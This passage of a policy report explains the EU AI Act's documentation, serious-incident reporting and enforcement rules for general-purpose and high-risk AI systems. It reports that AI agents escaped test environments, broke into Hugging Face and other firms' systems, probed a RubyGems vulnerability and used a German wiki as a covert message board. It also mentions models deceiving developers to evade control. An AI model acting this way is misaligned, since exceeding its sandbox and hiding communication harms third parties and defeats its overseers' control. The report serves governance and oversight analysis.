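That is one five-thousandth of the original computation. The company would need about 1.7 billion applications to reach the threshold.

The company may not know how much computation its supplier used, because the Code's form marks that figure as for the authorities only. If the company can't estimate it either, the guidelines use a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example is below both thresholds.

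A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. In its training summary, it covers only the data it added and names the original model.

The computation used to fine-tune a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on a million past decisions by biased recruiters could alter how the model ranks women while using a tiny fraction of the threshold computation. The UK company should still detect this, because the rules for high-risk systems require it to test its hiring tool whether or not it counts as a model provider. A company that fine-tuned a model for a use outside the high-risk list would often have no duty to document the change.

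### What the screening company can demand

The supplier should give the UK company the model's intended uses, acceptable use policy, input length limits and technical requirements, along with a general account of where the training data came from and how the supplier processed it. The company should read the acceptable use policy first, because the supplier may prohibit use in recruitment. The public summary may also help. If it shows that the training data contained little German, for example, the company should test German CVs with particular care.

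Other information depends on a request. In the sample log entry, the supplier had released a new version of the model on 12 January 2028. The company might ask:

1. How long will the old version remain available?
2. Does the new version read two-column documents differently?
3. Has the supplier tested whether the model rates applicants differently by gender or nationality, and with what result?

The company has a good claim to answers to the first two questions, because it needs them to integrate the model and keep its technical file accurate. The third is more contentious. The company must document the tool's accuracy for specific groups, and Article 53 entitles it to information that enables it to comply with the Act. The supplier could reply that the company can run such tests itself, and that under the Code's form only the authorities receive the description of bias measures. The company's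 argument is stronger if it asks for existing test results rather than details of the training data. Article 53(1)(b) does not clearly require the supplier to run a new test for one customer.

If the supplier signed the transparency chapter, it should normally answer within 14 days. Otherwise the UK company has to rely on Article 53, which sets no deadline, and on any written agreement between the two firms. According to Mätzler, it can also complain through a new AI Office channel for downstream providers. The AI Office could then demand the supplier's full documentation, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, so the UK company might never see the information it asked for.

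## What further records must providers of the most capable models keep?

If the supplier's language model is among the most capable, the supplier has far more duties to the AI Office than to the UK company. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test their models, manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act specifies few of the records involved, and most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice.

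### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The European Commission (2025) expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they reserve computing capacity well in advance. The two-week period can therefore start months before there is a model to test.

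Suppose that the supplier plans a new model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula from the previous section gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The notification would state this figure and explain how the supplier calculated it. To dispute the presumption of systemic risk, the supplier could use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The supplier bears the burden of proof and should comply in the meantime, because the duties apply until the European Commission tells it that the argument is accepted.

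The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody notified it of the model. It must also publish a list of such models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The four duties in Article 55

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
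- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

Only (a) and (c) mention documentation. A company could in theory assess its risks carefully and write very little down, but it would then struggle to prove that it had complied. The Code fills this gap by requiring documents for all four duties.

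### The safety framework

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a document setting out how a company manages systemic risk across its models. The framework must include:

- the criteria by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far;
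- the points in development that trigger extra tests;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- whether outsiders, such as governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. For each of the four risks, the signatory defines measurable "tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. One tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The current model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers, so that the signatory decides in advance what it would do if a later model reached it.

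The company must review its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. The review must record any times the company did not follow the framework, and why. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, shows what a framework could look like for an imaginary developer.

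### The Model Report

The framework applies to the whole company, while a Model Report explains why the company considers a particular model safe enough to release. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is useful to the AI Office because it commits the company in writing to reconsidering if those conditions arise.

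The report must also contain:

- a description of the model and the principles it is meant to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods and scoring;
- the safety measures and their limitations;
- the security measures and the kinds of attacker they should stop;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months;
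- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help the AI Office understand what a test involved, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of test runs, the chance that five random samples include such a run is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more samples, and the company must in any case include individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, although the company decides which runs those are.

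### Deadlines, retention and publication

| Record | Deadline | How long the company keeps it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after the provider crosses the threshold or knows it will | Not stated | The model's name, on the Commission's list |
| Safety framework | Approved within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; sent to the AI Office within five business days of approval | Not stated | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
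| Model Report | By the day of release | Not stated | A summary, on the same condition |
| Detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations, safety measures and integration into systems | On request | At least ten years after release | Nothing |
| Key decisions, and reasons for choosing particular methods | On request | Not stated | Nothing |

If the supplier finished its estimate on 1 March 2027 and used all the time allowed, it would notify the Commission on 15 March, approve its framework on 12 April and send it by 19 April. If it released the model on 1 September, the Model Report would be due that day. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days, until 22 September, if it considers that the supplier is acting in good faith. The supplier must then send, without delay, an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

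A company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, here by 1 March 2028. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. The company must also update the report before releasing a version that materially changes the model's capabilities. After a serious incident or an unexpected discovery, it need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to send the update, counted from its own internal approval, so approving the update slowly delays the deadline.

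The AI Office receives the full framework, and the full Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. Companies submit both through EU SEND, a platform that protects the integrity and authenticity of files, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. After submitting a report, a company cannot change the AI Office's copy without the office knowing. Records of key decisions are less protected, because a company need not keep them in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. That may be years later, and after an incident has given the company a reason to present them favourably.

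The UK company would see only the published summaries, which may omit sensitive commercial information. Even if the supplier had studied discrimination as a systemic risk and reported the results to the AI Office, the Code would not entitle the UK company to read them.

Most of these deadlines also depend on the model's release. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). But the first Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market, so a company could test a model for months before describing its risks to the AI Office in any detail. Purely internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

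### Outside evaluators and security

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. A signatory may skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. In the Model Report, it must either justify skipping outside testing or explain its choice of evaluator.

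Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Evaluators should also have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought (the text it generates while working through a problem) and a version with few safeguards. Without that version, they might measure how well the model refuses dangerous requests but learn little about what it could do if someone removed the safeguards.

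After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further testing. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Soares reports that the AI Office asked about external testing in its first formal requests for information.

For security, the company must keep a register of every device and location where it stores the parameters of an unreleased model, and check at least every six months who has access to them. It may replace the measures listed in the Code with others, but must show in the Model Report that the replacements achieve the same aim. The security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download.

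### Who signed, and what the others must show

In August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. The safety chapter is relevant to only a few signatories, because most do not make models with systemic risk.

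Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainty and to requirements stricter than the Act's, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The second objection has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention random samples, six-monthly updates or outside evaluators.

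A provider that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, may therefore still have to explain how its practices compare with it. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

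For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Until enforcement began, it treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### OpenAI's account of its compliance

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The statement cites the company's Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, for evaluating and managing serious risks, and a newer Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Code. It also cites the system cards OpenAI publishes with major releases, testing by outside experts, and the company's public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

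These public documents correspond to several of the Code's requirements. But the statement itself contains no evaluation results, no dates for Model Reports and no examples of the company departing from its framework. Having a procedure also doesn't prove that a company follows it. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May 2026.

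### Companies writing their own evidence

Providers write the Act's most demanding records themselves, describing their own conduct. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

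The criticism is partly too strong for signatories, which must justify their risk criteria and describe how they decided to proceed. But they give the full explanation only to the AI Office, and the Code does not specifically require them to explain why they stopped testing when they did. Providers' risk assessments are also difficult to compare. The research organisation GovAI, in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. Two companies could therefore both report an acceptable risk but mean different things by it.

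The main reply is that only the developer can see every training run, every internal test and any chain of thought it hides from users. The Code also notes that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows that it matters. An inspector could not recreate it later, so the company has to record it at the time.

This is a good reason for companies to record the facts, but a weaker one for letting them set the standard the AI Office uses to judge those facts. Regulators could define common risk tiers or a minimum test programme without seeing any company's private data, although fixed tests might soon become outdated and companies might train their models for them.

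The Code tries to separate the people in a company who take risks from the people who monitor those risks. A company is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for this. But the executives in these separate roles still work for the same company and may want the same release date. Staff who believe that a Model Report omits an important result can tell the AI Office through its confidential Whistleblower Tool, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

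## When must a serious incident be reported?

The AI Act defines "serious incident" once, and two reporting duties use that definition. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73, probably from December 2027. Providers of models with systemic risk have had to report them to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c) since August 2025. In 2026 OpenAI reported one security incident to the AI Office and did not report another. It is still unclear whether the Act required a report in either case.

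### The definition in Article 3(49)

The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

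All four points describe events that have already happened. If an engineer catches a fault in time, there is no serious incident, however bad the result could have been. The Act also doesn't define words such as "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how anyone can apply the threshold of seriousness uniformly, since the rest of the procedure depends on it.

Point (c) matters most for the screening tool. A tool that loses a third of the text from two-column CVs ranks applicants badly, which is not always unlawful but could be indirect discrimination if that layout were much more common among applicants of one ethnic origin. The word "indirectly" should also cover cases where a recruiter confirmed the rejection. Unlike the other points, (c) does not require the result to be serious, so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection would count as a serious incident.

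### Reports on high-risk systems

Under Article 73, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so the UK company would report to a German authority. It must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the tool and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In most cases the final deadline is 15 days.

Commentators disagree about when those 15 days begin. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, says the deadlines run once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a link or likely link. A practical guide, *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, counts from awareness of the incident, which is closer to the article's wording. Suppose the UK company learns on 3 October 2028 that applicants may have suffered discrimination, and traces this to its tool on 20 October. If the 15 days run from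 awareness, the report is due on 18 October, before the company has found the cause. If they run from the discovery of the link, the report is due on 4 November, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. If the company's developers repaired the tool overnight and overwrote version 4.2.1, they could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

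Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws, and makers of medical devices, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

### Reports on models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The Code of Practice sets specific time limits, as the law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The limits below are maximums for the first report.

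| Result of the incident | High-risk system, under Article 73 | Model with systemic risk, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
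| Breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | Complete report, with no fixed date | Update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. If the UK company sold its tool to employers across the EU and the tool discriminated in the same way everywhere, the company might have two days to report the incident instead of 15.

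The Code's five-day limit covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters, although Article 3(49) mentions neither and a break-in need not cause any of the four harms listed there. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that Commission guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but those guidelines are not binding. Companies that signed the Code have accepted the five-day limit, but a non-signatory such as Meta could argue that a break-in causing none of the listed harms creates no duty at all.

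### The draft guidance and the two templates

The Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 from 26 September to 7 November 2025. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so providers still have only the draft to base their procedures on.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims of the reporting duty, including an early warning system for authorities and clear accountability for providers. These aims can conflict, because warnings are most useful when they come early and cover minor events, but a company that expects to be held responsible has reason to wait until it is sure.

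According to Taylor Wessing, under the draft the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The draft concerns only high-risk systems, but the definition it interprets also applies to models, so a model provider can reasonably use it too.

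The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it was reportable. An authority can use these to see where the company lost time. A company that detected unfair rankings in March but recognised them as reportable only in October would have to explain the seven-month delay.

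The Commission published a separate template for model incidents in November 2025. The first report must cover seven subjects, as far as the provider knows:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the people it affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

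The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also adds any related patterns from monitoring after release. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it must record that. act legal notes that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems has one.

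### Hugging Face and RubyGems

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected a significant security breach. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test of their cybersecurity abilities. This chronology is from *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the research institute LawAI. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office.

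In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, including earlier cases in which models left their test environments.

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI said the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company said it could not confirm the allegation about the vulnerability.

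A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv and Soares both present a report as required by the Act, but the spokesperson's comments, as Euractiv reports them, show only that OpenAI did not file one. Euractiv also says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

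A case involving OpenAI is even less clear. In the spring, the company's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the incident, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the same account. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission could settle the conflict by publishing the dates of the reports it receives and the provisions they cite.

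The Commission has publicly demanded more careful reporting. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take. On Hugging Face, the AI Office found the documents OpenAI supplied insufficient and requested more, according to Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), as summarised by Constantin (*AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). OpenAI announced a new internal framework in September to speed up its reporting.

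### Does an incident during internal testing count?

OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duties in Article 55 begin only once a model is on the market. Zhang Ying's legal analysis in Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), bases a similar argument on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that an unreleased model has no provider with a duty to report.

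The Commission takes the opposite view and applies the duties from the start of pre-training. Article 52 gives this some support, because the duty to notify can arise long before release, which suggests that duties can apply to unreleased models. But this does not prove that every other duty starts at the same time. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models in testing.

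The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception fits the Hugging Face case badly. The Act's rules on such tests assume that someone planned them as real-world tests and obtained consent from participants. OpenAI had planned its test for an isolated environment, though one could argue that it became a real-world test when it reached another company's systems.

A narrower argument avoids the problem by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Arnold and Llerena report was involved in the test along with the unreleased model. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the research exclusion would not remove its duties for Sol, and the Code requires a report even when a model contributed only indirectly. This argument would not cover an incident that involved only unreleased models. Whether it covers RubyGems depends on which models the agents ran on in May and whether OpenAI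 had released them.

### Must harm have occurred, and how much?

Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face breach is hard to fit into Article 3(49). Nobody died or was injured, critical infrastructure kept working, and they see neither a breach of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. The draft guidance also suggests that the harm to property was not serious, if Hugging Face was able to repair its systems and suffered no lasting damage. The case under point (c) would have been stronger if the breach had exposed personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but most reported incidents of this kind exposed none.

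*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The claim that this incident was reportable is easiest to defend under the Code, because OpenAI signed it and an unauthorised break-in at another company is plainly a cybersecurity breach. The case for a duty to report is weaker under the Act alone, because the breach must have led to one of the four harms.

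In the RubyGems case, OpenAI says its agents retrieved public information and nobody suffered harm. If so, neither the Act nor the voluntary Code would require a report. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a vulnerability. That might count as a cyberattack under the Code, if an unsuccessful attempt can be a "serious" breach. It would still not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) without proof of harm.

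Arnold and Llerena examine reporting duties under American state laws. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if this also demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets all these conditions. They object that a company may need to investigate to find out whether it does, although reporting laws are meant to bring such information to light.

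The EU threshold is much lower, since one death or one breach of fundamental rights obligations is enough. But the objection also applies to Article 3(49), which makes reporting depend on harm that may take months to establish. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity, or show that safety measures failed. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach. Even on OpenAI's own account of the RubyGems incident, it would probably have had to report that too if the agents were not supposed to have access to the registry.

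The drawback of Arnold and Llerena's test is that software behaves unexpectedly every day, and a company that reported every instance would send the AI Office more reports than it could handle. They recognise this, and accept a wide range of reportable events only where the reports are short.

A company may also report an event when it doubts that it has to. Hennis points to the Code's statement that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes an unnecessary report less risky. The penalties also favour reporting, since a missed report can lead to a fine, whereas an unnecessary one mainly takes time and prompts some unwelcome questions.

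### What a provider needs before the two-day clock starts

Suppose a grid operator tells the UK company's model supplier on a Monday that an agent built on the supplier's model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption. If the supplier signed the Code, its first report is due on Wednesday. Two days is too short to build a logging system or negotiate access to the grid operator's records, so much of what goes into the report must already exist on Monday.

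| What the first report must explain | Record or arrangement needed in advance |
|---|---|
| When the incident began and ended | Logs with synchronised clocks |
| Which model was involved | A register of versions, with the dates and customers of each |
| What led to the harm | Stored inputs, outputs and actions, kept long enough to search |
| Who suffered harm | Emergency contacts at customers, and a contractual right to ask them |
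| What evidence exists | An index of who holds which logs, and a way to suspend deletion |
| What the provider has done | A dated record of who made each decision |

The provider should also record when it first learned that its model might be involved, because the Code's two-day period starts then. For Article 73, *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* likewise describes the duty as detecting incidents, escalating them and preserving evidence. Someone must be authorised to approve reports on weekends.

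A first report may be incomplete, so the supplier does not have to find the root cause by the deadline. It must still keep the records it will need to find the cause later, although these may not be detailed enough to reconstruct the event. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

The AI Office may ask for more than the template does. Arnold and Llerena ask how long it took to detect the Hugging Face breach and then to contain it, whether anyone had observed similar events before, and when the company alerted the people affected. These questions would suit any incident, but a company can answer them only if its staff recorded warnings when they first saw them, including those that seemed unimportant.

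The deadlines in both reporting tracks depend on what the company knows, which is a weakness. A company that monitors its models closely will discover more incidents and have to file more reports than one that does not. The Code partly corrects this by requiring monitoring after release. Hennis notes that the Code's suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, which could have drawn attention to both RubyGems and the German wiki.

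### Proposals to cover near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Act does not use the term. Under the Code, signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework or update a Model Report if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. The final report on a serious incident must include any near misses that were probably connected to it. But signatories have no duty to report a near miss on its own, so the AI Office may learn of one only after a related serious incident.

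The events of 2026 support a wider reporting duty. The RubyGems incident came about two months before the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI has admitted that it saw signals it could have acted on sooner. A duty to report models leaving their test environments might have brought the problem to the AI Office before another company was broken into. It would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the signals and passed them on, and the company's own procedures failed at that step.

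Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report some events before harm results, including events involving unreleased models. To limit the burden, companies could report less urgent events periodically, in combined and anonymised form. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has gone further and called for a legal duty to publish traces showing what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

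cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by a European think tank, asks the Commission to clarify the position of serious incidents that arise before a model reaches the market. It suggests aviation as an example, because independent accident investigators there examine test flights as well as certified operations. An investigator of this kind would not have to rely on the company's own description of events, but cep doubts whether the AI Office has the mandate or resources for such a role.

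How a near-miss reporting system should work depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals differ in their goals and sometimes recommend conflicting designs. If the aim is to learn from mistakes, authorities could promise confidentiality and not fine companies for what they report, but these protections would make it harder to hold companies responsible. The Commission's draft guidance uses one form for both aims.

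Stricter duties could also make companies less open. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, Laseter warns that rules which unintentionally discourage voluntary reports could leave governments and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure. That is a real risk if the first company to report is investigated before any other.

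Voluntary disclosure has been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

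## Who can demand the records, and how have those powers been used?

National market surveillance authorities can force companies to hand over records on most high-risk systems, but they will have little to ask for before December 2027. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has this power over general-purpose models. It has sent model providers several rounds of questions since August 2026, but by 6 December it had not announced formal proceedings or a fine.

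### What a national authority can see

Under Article 21, if a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider of a high-risk system must supply all the information and documentation needed to show that the system complies, in a language the authority easily understands. The provider must also give access to the automatic logs under its control.

The applicant rejected in March 2028 could complain to a German market surveillance authority, as Article 85 allows anyone to do. The authority would have to take the complaint into account but would not have to give the applicant a ruling. Under Article 21, it could ask the UK company for the technical file and the logs. That article does not cover the employer, which may hold the only record of what recruiter R-08 did. However, Article 26(12) requires deployers such as the employer to cooperate with authorities. Article 74 also extends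 the EU's general market surveillance regulation to deployers, so inspectors can demand documents from them and arrive unannounced.

Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as it needs them for its work. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and has already exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. For the screening tool, it could submit the same CV in one column and in two. That test would expose the fault, so the authority would probably never become entitled to the code that caused it.

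The UK company can't hand over information it never received, such as details of how its supplier trained the language model. If the authority can't finish its investigation without missing information about the model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Equality bodies and confidentiality

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation created or maintained under the Act if they need it for their mandate. They must tell the market surveillance authority about each request. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the body can ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body might want a test here because the UK company ran the bias tests in the technical file itself, on CVs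 it chose.

Article 78 requires everyone who receives records under the Act to keep them confidential, and it protects trade secrets and source code in particular. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The rejected applicant therefore can't use a complaint to obtain the technical file. When a police, migration or asylum authority is itself the provider of a high-risk system, the technical file stays on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

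### National authorities and the AI Office

The Future of Privacy Forum counted five member states that had notified a single point of contact by the summer of 2026. That count is a poor measure of how many authorities can do the work, because a member state can notify a contact point that has hardly any staff, and some of the designated supervisors have existed for years. For example, Article 74 generally assigns banks' AI systems to financial regulators and police systems to data protection authorities. These bodies have inspectors, but they may not have any who can test a language model.

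The Omnibus moved supervision of AI systems to the AI Office where the same company made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 also covered AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A single supervisor can examine the model and the product together, without the 30-day procedure under Article 75. But each additional system adds to the workload of the AI Office, which also supervises every general-purpose model on the EU market.

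### From a question to a fine

Four articles set out the Commission's main powers over model providers.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information needed to assess compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, and demand access to it | The answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
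| 93 | Request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, measures against a systemic risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The step is necessary and appropriate; for measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to answer preliminary findings |

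The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 53 without first evaluating its model, and it can also fine one just for refusing access or giving a misleading answer. But it must evaluate the model before it can use Article 93 to require new safeguards against a systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding instead of pursuing the matter further.

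Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Commission requires the information by formal decision, the company can also be fined for not answering. Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, which the provider must answer.

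The Commission seems to work in two steps. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and the company then risks a fine for not replying. A company that ignored the first request would probably get another chance, although Articles 91 and 101 do not guarantee one.

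### What access to a model means

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of access and procedure. The Commission may demand the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The provider may have to give the Commission every level of access that its own employees have.

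The provider may also have to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission does with the model. This prevents the provider from learning which tests the inspectors ran and training the model to pass them. But it also leaves the provider without its own record to use in disputing the results. The provider must then rely on the Commission's file, which it may see only after receiving preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full documents, while the provider gets redacted copies of those the findings mention.

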